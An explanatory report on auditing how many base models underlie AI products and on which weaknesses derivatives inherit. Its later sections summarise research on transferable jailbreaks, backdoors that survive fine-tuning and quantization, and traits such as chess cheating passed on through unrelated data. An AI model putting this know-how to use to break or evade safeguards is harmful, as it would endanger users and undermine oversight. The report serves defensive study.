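| 2 March | B | Nova | No difference found | Consistent with Nova |
| 16 March | A | Nova | Different, confirmed by a repeat | Unknown |
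| 16 March | B | Nova | No difference found | Consistent with Nova |
| 18 March | A | Pico | No difference found | Consistent with Pico |

Account A's service changed between 2 and 16 March, while account B's apparently didn't. The auditor should list Birch under both Nova and Pico for March, with the dates and accounts for each. The model that account A received on 16 March is unknown, because the comparison with Pico came two days later.

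## From uncertain matches to a count of base models

After testing, an auditor has some certain matches, some doubtful ones, and some products that match nothing. Even a few doubtful matches matter, because one wrong match can merge two large groups of products.

### How often the tests are wrong

LeafBench, a benchmark from Shao, Li and colleagues' *SoK* (2025), tests eight fingerprinting methods on the same 149 model instances. The instances come from seven open-weight models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters and cover 13 kinds of modification. Some modifications, such as fine-tuning, merging and quantization, change the weights. Others, such as system prompts, sampling settings and retrieval, change only how the model runs. Each method had to decide whether each instance came from each of 13 source models, a total of 1,937 pairs.

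The detection rate in the table is the share of related pairs that a method matches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs. The last three columns give the AUC for three kinds of modified model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it compares | Detection at 1% false matches | Fine-tuned | Merged | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
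| PDF | Spread of the attention weights, layer by layer | 99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| REEF | Activations | 63% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | How the weights would change in response to a text | 37% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| MMD test | Distribution of answers | 36% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| SEF | Average content of answers | 28% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
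| LLMmap | Answers to eight questions | 25% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| TRAP | Answers to specially optimised prompts | 23% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The two methods that compare weights directly were close to perfect. One of them, PDF, produced the 0.927 score in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. The four methods that compare answers did little better than guessing on fine-tuned models. System prompts and other changes that leave the weights alone reduced the performance of these methods less, and TRAP's AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.77.

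Overall accuracy is a misleading measure on this benchmark. LLMmap was right 84% of the time. If the seven families are about the same size, only about one pair in seven is related, so a program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time.

Methods that compare answers also did worse when the source was a pretrained model than when it was the version tuned to follow instructions. For Mistral-7B, LLMmap's AUC was 0.52 with the pretrained model and 0.74 with the tuned one. An auditor who can see only a product's answers should therefore compare them with answers from the tuned version of each candidate, then use records to trace the matching version to its base.

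Newer methods have improved on these results. *SELF* (2025), which compares weights, reports 97.9% detection on 65 LeafBench models. Its main failure was a merged model that contained only a very small share of TinyLlama. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' answers. It swaps neighbouring letters in a few words of each prompt and compares how the two models' answers change. This detected 40% of related pairs on LeafBench, the highest rate among the answer-only methods compared in the paper.

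Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, report that their method detected 88% of the 98 related pairs in their own benchmark, which also included 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma uses multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently gives a particular wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give. Older methods did very badly on this benchmark, partly because in many pairs one model received a bare prompt and the other a chat-formatted prompt. When every model received bare prompts, the best older method detected 82% of related pairs and Stemma detected 90%. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a score alone.

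### Weighing records, weights and answers together

Forensic scientists combine evidence with Bayes' theorem, which Weir (2007), in *The rarity of DNA profiles*, gives as

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the auditor's odds, before seeing the test result, that two products are related, meaning that they share a base model. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often that result occurs for related pairs as for unrelated ones. If a test matches 40% of related pairs and 1% of unrelated pairs, a match has a likelihood ratio of 40. With prior odds of 1 to 100, a match raises the odds to 40 to 100, a probability of 29%.

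A second match from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the odds to 1,600 to 100, a probability of 94%. But two tests that compare answers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 30% of related pairs and 0.8% of unrelated pairs match on both tests. The likelihood ratio for a double match is then 30/0.8, or 37.5, which is no better than for a single match. An auditor can check for this by running both tests on pairs whose relationship is known and counting how often both are wrong.

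Shared training data is one reason unrelated models can appear to match. Wu and colleagues, who developed TokenPrint, compared models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The RWKV models scored 0.43 with the Pythia models, compared with 0.15 for models with no known relationship, even though RWKV and Pythia have different architectures and share no weights. Other tests based on likely next words could easily produce the same false match.

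*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), a robotics paper, proposes a formal rule that adding an exact duplicate of a source must leave the total evidence unchanged. An auditor can apply the rule by grouping evidence by origin and counting each origin once. Several news outlets reported Cursor's admission that it had used Kimi K2.5, but their reports count as one source because they all repeat that admission, while Moonshot's own statement counts as a second.

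Records, weights and answers tend to have different weaknesses, so they work well together. For example, a weight test can expose a false label on a model page. Comparing the product's answers with those of a local copy can then help show whether the product runs the file the auditor tested.

Several scores from the same weights still need to be combined into one. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA turns four weight scores into one probability, using a formula fitted to pairs of models whose relationship is known. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and leaves anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 unresolved. When a score is missing, modelDNA substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, which pushes the result towards "unrelated". That suits a tool designed to avoid false accusations, but in a count it would make missed matches more common.

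### A hundred products and 37 false links

Suppose 100 products run on six base models, A to F, which have 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5 products. The auditor doesn't know this and compares every product with every other. That makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, of which 1,250 share a base model and 3,700 don't.

A test with a 1% false-match rate will produce about 37 false links. If it also detects 40% of the related pairs, it will produce 500 true links, so 93% of all links will be correct. The count of base models can still be badly wrong. The five products on base F form 475 pairs with products on other bases, and the chance that none of these pairs is falsely linked is 0.99⁴⁷⁵, or less than 1%. If the auditor counts each connected group of products as one base model, and if errors are independent and true links connect all the products in each family, then all six families will merge about 98%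 of the time and the auditor will report one base model instead of six.

The same arithmetic applies to DNA databases. In an Arizona database of 65,493 profiles, investigators found two people whose DNA matched at nine places. The estimated probability of the profile they shared was 1 in 754 million. But the database contains more than two billion pairs of profiles, and Weir calculates that the chance of at least one such match was about 94%. Shared ancestry makes matches more likely than this calculation assumes, much as shared training data makes matches between models more likely.

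One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by the 4,950 pairs gives a false-match rate of about 1 in 100,000 per pair. This lowers the expected number of false links from 37 to 0.037, and the chance of getting any is less than 4%.

It is hard to show that a test is this accurate. If a test makes no false matches on n independent unrelated pairs, its false-match rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. modelDNA made no false matches on 107 pairs, so its rate could be as high as 2.8%, enough for about 100 false links in this example. Confirming a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches.

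Combining results from different models can also make a test look more reliable than it is. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports no false positives in 300 control answers from three models. It calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each model separately and uses the highest, because pooling the answers would assume that all three models had the same rate. When its assumptions hold, the fast weight test from Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because its p-values are exact, so the auditor can set the cut-off at 0.00001.

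The auditor can also make fewer comparisons. Testing the 100 products against a reference copy of each of the six base models takes 600 comparisons, 500 of them between unrelated models. A 1% false-match rate produces about five false matches. None of these leads the auditor to merge two families, because the auditor already knows that the reference models are separate. This method works only for base models of which the auditor has a reference copy.

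### Groups that a single link cannot merge

Database engineers face a similar problem when they decide which records describe the same person or business. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives the example of three records for "Sakura Sushi", one with a Portland address, one with a Seattle address, and one with only the name. The record with only the name matches both of the others, so software that follows every match merges two restaurants without comparing their addresses.

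The paper's remedy, called verified merge, has three steps:

1. Put each record in a group with its single best match, without following further links.
2. If a link connects two groups, choose up to three typical records from each and compare every pair across the groups.
3. Merge the groups only if all of these pairs match.

The paper measures results by F1, which combines the share of links that are correct with the share of true links found. On one large dataset, following every link cut F1 from 0.667 to 0.002, while verified merge kept it at 0.667. The paper concludes that following every link is safe when more than 90% of the original links are correct, but its results include an exception. On a dataset of place names, following every link reduced F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 even though 99% of the links were correct. In the example with 100 products, 93% correct links were not enough either.

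Verified merge needs a test that seldom misses a true match. Three products from each group make nine pairs, and a test that detects 40% of true matches would match all nine only about once in 4,000 tries, even if the groups shared a base model. An auditor with a weak test can instead count the matching pairs. For example, records and weight tests might show that ten products share one base model and that five others also share one, which gives 50 pairs between the two groups. About 20 pairs should match if the groups have the same base, and an average of 0.5 if they don't. Requiring at least five matches would wrongly merge unrelated groups of these sizes about once in 7,000 audits, and would almost never keep related groups apart.

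This calculation assumes independent errors. If two base models learned from much the same data, many pairs could falsely match at once, and no grouping rule would correct that. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) warns that clustering can also discard a single high-scoring link, even though it may be nearly certain. A confirmed statement from both companies should therefore join a product to its base even if no other product links to it.

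Auditors should be careful with software made for removing duplicate records. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), groups of duplicates grow more slowly than the total number of records. But a popular base model can keep the same share of a growing market, so software designed for small groups may split that model's products into several groups.

A test can be good at finding a model's relatives but bad at sorting models into groups. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. A model's closest match came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But when Bruckner divided the models into 19 groups by similarity, the groups matched the families barely better than chance, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.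 This was partly because one "family" was a collection of 17 models from unrelated developers.

### Missed links inflate the count

A stricter threshold produces fewer false links but misses more true ones. If the detection rate in the example fell to 5%, about 34 of the 100 products would have no link to any other product on the same base. An auditor who counted each of these as a separate base would report at least 34 base models instead of six. Small families split first. Even at a 40% detection rate, the links would connect all five products on base F only about half the time.

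These figures again assume independent errors, but matching is likely to miss all of a heavily modified product's links at once. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B is a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found its answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

A product without a match belongs in an "unidentified" category. For image generators, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) instead adds a new branch to the family tree when a set of images is far from every registered base model. This helps a registry grow, but in a count, every missed match would add an extra base model.

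### The effective number of base models

A plain count treats base A, with 40 products, the same as base F, with five. The effective number of base models takes the shares into account. It is the number of equally used base models that would be as concentrated as the real market, and there are two common ways to calculate it. If pᵢ is the share of base i, they are

N₂ = 1 / Σpᵢ² and N₁ = exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ).

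For the shares in the example, Σpᵢ² = 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.26, so N₂ is 3.8. The sum inside N₁, known as the entropy, is 1.53, so N₁ is 4.6.

N₂ is better for judging how far one flaw could spread, because its inverse, 0.26, is the chance that two randomly drawn products share a base model. N₁ gives more weight to small base models, so it is better for tracking whether a market is losing variety. The earlier figure of about 6.5 equally used model families on AI Ping is an N₁. If all the products on base F moved to base E, the plain count would fall from 6 to 5 and N₁ from 4.6 to 4.3, but N₂ would fall only from 3.85 to 3.77. N₂ is also less sensitive to mistakes about small families, though wrongly merging A and B would reduce it to 2.2.

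The shares can also be weighted by users. Suppose one of the five products on base E is very popular:

| | Share of products | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 40% | 20% |
| Base B | 25% | 10% |
| Base C | 15% | 5% |
| Base D | 10% | 3% |
| Base E | 5% | 60% |
| Base F | 5% | 2% |
| **N₂** | **3.8** | **2.4** |
| **N₁** | **4.6** | **3.3** |

Base E is tied for the fewest products but has three times as many users as base A. Shares of requests would be an even better measure if the companies disclosed them, since one person may use several products. They would also let the auditor divide a product that uses several base models, for example by counting 80% of Birch towards Pico and 20% towards Nova.

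### Unidentified products and unseen base models

Suppose the auditor identifies the base model for only 80 of the 100 products: 32 on A, 20 on B, 12 on C, 8 on D, and 4 each on E and F. The other 20 might all run on these six base models, or each might have its own, so the total is between 6 and 26.

The effective number also becomes a range. It is lowest if all 20 unidentified products run on A, which gives an N₂ of 3.0, and highest if each has a separate base model, which gives 5.9. Weighting products by users makes the range much narrower if the unidentified products have few users. If they have 3% of all users between them, N₂ is between 2.3 and 2.5. An auditor with limited time should therefore try to identify the most popular products first.

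The range should also account for products with conflicting evidence. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, gave one-word answers as close to those of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as two samples from the same model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. With no other evidence, an auditor should report two counts, one that includes Palmyra as a separate base model and one that doesn't.

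These ranges cover products on the auditor's list. If the list is a random sample from a larger market, some base models may not appear in it at all. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. A widely used estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of base models seen, f₁ is the number seen in exactly one product, and f₂ is the number seen in exactly two. The estimator relies on the rarest base models in the sample because they say most about those it missed.

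The formula comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If base i appears λᵢ times on average in a sample, the chance of missing it is about exp(−λᵢ), the chance of seeing it once is about λᵢ exp(−λᵢ), and the chance of seeing it twice is about λᵢ² exp(−λᵢ)/2. Adding these up over all base models gives the expected values of f₀ (the number missed), f₁ and f₂. For these expected values, the inequality implies that f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The estimate is therefore a lower limit on the total number of base models.

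Suppose a market of several thousand products has the same shares as the example, and the auditor samples 20 products at random. Nine run on A, five on B, three on C, two on D, one on E and none on F. The auditor has seen five base models, one of them once and one twice, so the estimate is 5 + 1/2 = 5.5, compared with a true number of six.

The method assumes that the products are a random sample and that the auditor has grouped them correctly. Missed links are especially harmful because they create false base models that appear only once. If the auditor failed to link three of the nine A products to anything, the sample would appear to contain eight base models, four of them seen once, and the estimate would rise to 8 + 16/2 = 16. The formula also can't correct for products that the auditor sampled but failed to identify. If no base model appears exactly twice, the formula divides by zero.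 A common alternative replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)).

### A template for reporting the count

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the count and to see which results depend on weak evidence. One useful check is to count again without the matches that rest on answers alone. The entries below are for the example with 80 identified products, assuming that only answers link any product to base F.

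| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Products and dates | All 100 products in one named directory, tested 1–14 March |
| Meaning of "same base model" | Weights that descend from the same random initialisation |
| Evidence | Records for 35 products, weight tests for 25, answers alone for 20; 20 unidentified |
| False-match rates | 1 in 100,000 for weight tests; 1% for answer tests, with the number of unrelated pairs used to measure it |
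| Grouping rule | No merger of two groups on one answer match; confirmed records can join a product to a group on their own |
| Base models identified | 6 |
| Possible total | 6 to 26 |
| Effective number (N₂) by products | 3.0 to 5.9 |
| Effective number (N₂) by users | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Without matches based on answers alone | 5 identified; possible total 5 to 45 |
| Base models outside the list | Not estimated, because the directory is not a random sample of the market |

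## Which weaknesses products inherit from a shared base

If 40 of 100 products run on the same base model, a flaw in that model could affect all 40 or only a few, depending on where the flaw is. A flaw in the weights is present in every product that uses those weights. A failure of a company's servers affects only the products that depend on them, though those products may run on different base models.

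The table shows which of the five invented products are at risk if something goes wrong with Nova. Acorn is a wrapper around Nova, Birch buys Nova through a relay, Cedar runs its own fine-tuned copy of Nova, Dogwood runs a version of Orbit fine-tuned on Nova's answers, and Elm runs Pico.

| What goes wrong | What a product must share with Nova to be affected | Products at risk |
|---|---|---|
| An adversarial prompt works on Nova | Nothing, but shared weights or similar training make success more likely | Acorn, Birch and Cedar most; Dogwood less; Elm least |
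| Nova's weights contain a backdoor | Weights | Acorn, Birch and Cedar |
| Nova's answers carry a hidden trait | Training on those answers and, for a strong effect, the same base | Derivatives of Nova trained on its answers; Dogwood slightly |
| Nova's download file contains harmful code | The file, or an unsafe copy of it | Cedar |
| Nova's servers fail | The provider | Acorn and Birch |
| Nova's developer withdraws the hosted model | The provider | Acorn and Birch |

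### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt, or "jailbreak", gets a model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. An attacker who has a model's weights can use software to search for such prompts, then try them on other products. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues showed that this could work even on closed models, using prompts made on Vicuna and Guanaco, two derivatives of Llama. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that the prompts succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this helped the prompts work on OpenAI's models.

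Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether fine-tuned models inherit this weakness. They made 40 derivatives by fine-tuning eight open chat models on five datasets each. To attack each derivative, they made prompts for 100 harmful requests using only the original model and its other derivatives. The prompts worked 63% to 89% of the time, depending on the original model. Almost none of the requests worked without the attack.

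Prompts made on an unrelated model generally did worse, but many still worked more than 60% of the time. Those made on Llama-2-13B, the weakest source, worked on unrelated targets about 37% of the time on average. Prompts made on Qwen-7B were an exception, working better on derivatives of a DeepSeek model than on Qwen's own.

The difference was much larger for an older attack in the same study. Tan and colleagues generated the attack's prompts using Llama-2-7B and a version of Vicuna-7B derived from it. The prompts worked 40% of the time on other derivatives of Llama-2-7B, but 0.6% to 22% of the time on derivatives of the other seven models. The lowest figure was for derivatives of Llama-2-13B, which has the same developer and nearly the same name but separate weights.

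Similar training can help an attack carry over from one model to another even when they share no weights. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an attack spread over several turns of conversation. The attack was trained against Google's open model Gemma-3-27B and succeeded 70% of the time on Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Source of the attack | Related targets | Unrelated targets |
|---|---|---|
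| Each of eight models (Tan and colleagues, newer attack) | 63–89% | Often above 60%; 37% on average from Llama-2-13B |
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna (Tan and colleagues, older attack) | 40% | 0.6–22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (*Not All Turns Matter*) | 64% on Qwen2.5-72B | 43% on GPT-OSS-20B; 45% on Llama-3.1-8B |

In the last row, "related" only means that the models belong to the same family. Models of different sizes normally start from separate random weights, so similar data and training methods are the more likely explanation.

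Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this explanation more directly. They ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest in each model. A pair's similarity score was the number of these neighbour links that appeared in both models, divided by the number that appeared in either. Every pair with a high score also shared many jailbreaks. Some pairs with low scores did too, so a low score does not guarantee safety.

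The researchers then trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreak prompts that worked on the student became more effective against the teacher, although the two shared no weights. An attacker could therefore use Dogwood's model to look for prompts that jailbreak Nova.

The results for derivatives come mostly from light fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues trained each derivative for a single pass over 8,000 to 80,000 examples, a far smaller change than Cursor made to Kimi K2.5. Further training on human preferences lowered the attack success rate from 62–83% to 54–76%, while quantization made little difference. Models that also accept images may inherit less. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) found that images used to break such a model often stop working after full fine-tuning, though a more elaborate attack could still exploit the shared base.

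Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model derived from Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning made the model better at recognising malicious commands, but mainly by strengthening its reaction to commands written out in full. This gives attackers a new way to evade it. Models derived from a base model can therefore have weaknesses even if tests of the base model find none.

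### Filters and product instructions

Two products with identical weights may respond differently to the same attack, because each company can add its own instructions and filter what goes in and out of the model. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a Qwen model were much less successful on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on several open models. Possible reasons include filters on the hosted service and Claude's size and safety training.

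If a prompt gets past the model with probability s, and an independent filter catches a share c of such prompts, the attack succeeds with probability

s(1 − c).

With s at 70% and c at 90%, the result is 7%. If every company builds its own filter, the attacker may need a different prompt for each product. But if Acorn and Birch both rely on a filter run by Nova's developer, a single prompt that evades the filter works on both products. The filter is then another shared component, which a count of base models does not include.

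Tan and colleagues tested several defences on derivatives of four models. A filter for unnatural-looking text had no effect, because the adversarial prompts read like ordinary language. Reminding the model to behave safely lowered the attacks' success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Training that disrupts the model's internal patterns for harmful answers lowered it by 14 to 22 points.

Tan and colleagues' own defence cut the success rate to between 18% and 31%. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders the base model's hidden units and rescales its attention weights, without changing its answers. Reordering alone shouldn't help, because standard training doesn't depend on the units' order. Rescaling does affect later training and may explain the improvement, but the defence needs an independent test. The defence would also hide the model's ancestry from the fast weight test.

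### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model's weights that makes the model do what an attacker wants when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and can pass ordinary tests. Someone who planted a backdoor in a base model before its release could affect every product that uses those weights.

Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors much more than others. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in Qwen and Llama models, then fine-tuned them twice on clean data, first on the task that the backdoor targeted and then on a different one. Common types of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, but a type designed so that ordinary fine-tuning would reinforce it kept more than 99%.

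A company may not notice that a backdoor has survived. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that reveals the product's hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning for an unrelated task. The model scored 91.55% on the new task, compared with 91.68% for a model with no backdoor.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the method. LoRA leaves every original weight in place, including those that carry the backdoor, and *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proposes a modified version to overcome this. Reinforcement learning may not remove the backdoor either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

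A backdoor can also stay inactive until someone modifies the model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors that become active when a company merges the model with another, and also tests other changes to a Llama model with one of these backdoors. After light fine-tuning, harmful requests still succeeded less than 1% of the time. After quantization to 8 bits, they succeeded 92% of the time with the trigger and 73% without it. Since most requests succeeded even without the trigger, most of the damage came from a general loss of safety rather than the backdoor. Testing the model before quantization would have revealed neither problem.

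Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. The results show what can survive in a derivative, not how many published models contain a backdoor.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, describes how a model can acquire another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than before. This happened when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

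Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights w, and the teacher's preference adds a small change d. For a given input, let the table J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first small training step moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

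dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, even if the input is only a list of numbers. This argument doesn't apply when the two models have different starting weights, because the teacher's change then has no such connection to the student's weights.

Later experiments showed that a trait can sometimes pass between different base models, but much more weakly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied what small Pythia models had in common. The middle column below shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded every control student's.

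| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In OLMo models, the median increase was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise. The increase was smallest when they shared random starting weights but not training data, so sharing those weights matters less than being the same trained model.

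Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on these lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

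The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student with the same base on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the prompts with men's names. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model without this training.

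Testing for one suspected trait may miss what a student model inherits from its teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models preferences for particular colours, animals and cities. In 75% of their tests, the student's preference rose more for another option in the same category than for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make a student prefer green.

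Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments it disappeared with full fine-tuning, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found it in a small Pythia model that was fully fine-tuned. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one. A product's system prompt could therefore suppress an inherited trait, and a later change to the prompt could bring it back.

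This route matters most to an auditor when a company trains one derivative of a base model on another's answers. Even if Cedar's developer removed every suspicious word from those answers, the training could still pass on the other model's habits.

### Unsafe model files

Model files in Python's "pickle" format, which many older models use, can run code on the computer that opens them. This danger comes from the file format rather than the weights, so a developer can avoid it by saving the same weights in a format such as SafeTensors, which can't contain executable code.

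Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. They searched public code for the models' names and followed the base-model declarations on Hugging Face. Most of the models whose use they examined in detail had problems with code that runs when a file loads.

| Where they looked | What they found |
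|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models, in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 185 packages from projects that mention a flagged model |
| Derivatives | 419 models made from 136 flagged ones |
| Web apps on Hugging Face | 1,239 apps that mention a flagged model |

One flagged model, a text classifier called distilbert-student, appeared in 449 projects and 82 web apps. It also had 24 derivatives, of which only four had switched to SafeTensors and most had not been scanned. The scanner had flagged 43 of all 419 derivatives, but that count may be too low because it leaves out unscanned models.

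A mention of a model in code doesn't prove that anyone is in danger. The most frequently mentioned model exists only for software tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined how projects load the files. Of the 554 relevant loading steps they identified, 553 met the conditions for the flagged problem. They found no project that checked a file's origin or integrity before loading it. The study doesn't show that attackers have exploited any of these projects.

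Files other than the main weights can also be dangerous. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns about malicious adapters, altered tokenizers and scripts that run when a model loads. It recommends signing files, checking hashes and opening models in an isolated environment. Two products with the same base model can therefore have different risks if only one company downloaded an unsafe copy.

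### Outages and withdrawals

If Nova's servers fail, Acorn stops working, and so does Birch unless its relay can switch to another model or host. Cedar keeps running because it has its own copy. A failure at a shared provider can also take down products with different base models, and a list of base models wouldn't show that risk. On 18 November 2025, a global failure at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X unavailable to many users. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a bot-detection file, making it too large for the software on its servers. Most traffic was back to normal after about three hours.

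A product that uses a popular open-weight model can reduce this risk by switching between hosts. If two hosts are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But their failures aren't independent if both rely on Cloudflare or the same data centre.

A supplier can also cut off a particular customer. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said that Anthropic had withdrawn most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News organisations had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. Other products that used Claude were unaffected, so the cause was Windsurf's relationship with Anthropic, not a problem with the model.

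Governments can have a similar effect, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Other companies could still run DeepSeek's published weights. Neither a developer nor a government can switch off copies that people have already downloaded, although a licence or a law may make it illegal to use them.

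### The case against monoculture

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security experts published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing. They compared this dominance to a monoculture, a single crop that one disease can destroy. Because most computers ran the same software, one attack could spread to nearly all of them. They suggested that no operating system should run more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

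The effective number of base models, N₂, makes the argument more precise. Suppose each base model has the same probability q of a serious flaw in a given year, flaws occur independently, and a flaw affects every product on that base. The average share of products affected is q, however concentrated the market is. The variance of that share is

q(1 − q)Σpᵢ² = q(1 − q)/N₂,

where pᵢ is base i's share of products. Concentration leaves the average unchanged but makes the results more extreme.

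In the earlier example of 100 products on six base models, N₂ was 3.8. If q is 5%, five products are affected on average, with a standard deviation of 11. If each product had its own base model, the average would still be five, but the standard deviation would be only 2.2. The chance that 40 or more products are affected together is slightly above 5% with six shared base models and practically zero with separate ones.

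Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that sharing a tool can lead to worse results even when the tool is more accurate than what it replaces. Suppose two employers hire one person each, one after the other, from two equally good candidates and one unsuitable one. The employers' own reviewers rank the unsuitable candidate first 10% of the time and second 50% of the time. A shared tool never ranks that candidate first and ranks them second only 44% of the time.

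With the shared tool, the first employer takes the top candidate and the second takes the next. One of them hires the unsuitable candidate 44% of the time. With independent reviewers, the first employer makes this mistake 10% of the time. If it doesn't, the second makes it when its own reviewers rank the unsuitable candidate first (10%), or second behind the person who has just been hired (25%). The total is

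0.10 + 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.415, or 41.5%.

The better tool produces more bad hires because the second employer no longer gets an independent opinion. If chance decides who hires first, each employer is still better off using the tool, whatever the other does. When the other employer uses it, for example, the risk of a bad hire is 22% with the tool and 22.5% without. The result depends on these numbers, and an accurate enough tool would be better for everyone.

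### Repairing one base for everyone

Defenders of a shared base reply that a popular model gets more testing, and that its developer can repair a flaw once for everyone. In the calculation above, q would then be lower for a popular model. If one heavily tested base had a 1% chance of a serious flaw each year, and 100 little-tested ones had a 5% chance each, flaws would affect an average of one product a year with the shared base and five with separate bases. But with the shared base, all 100 products would be affected at once, about once a century. Which is better depends on how much worse it is for products to fail together than one at a time. A hospital that can switch to another product would probably prefer separate failures.

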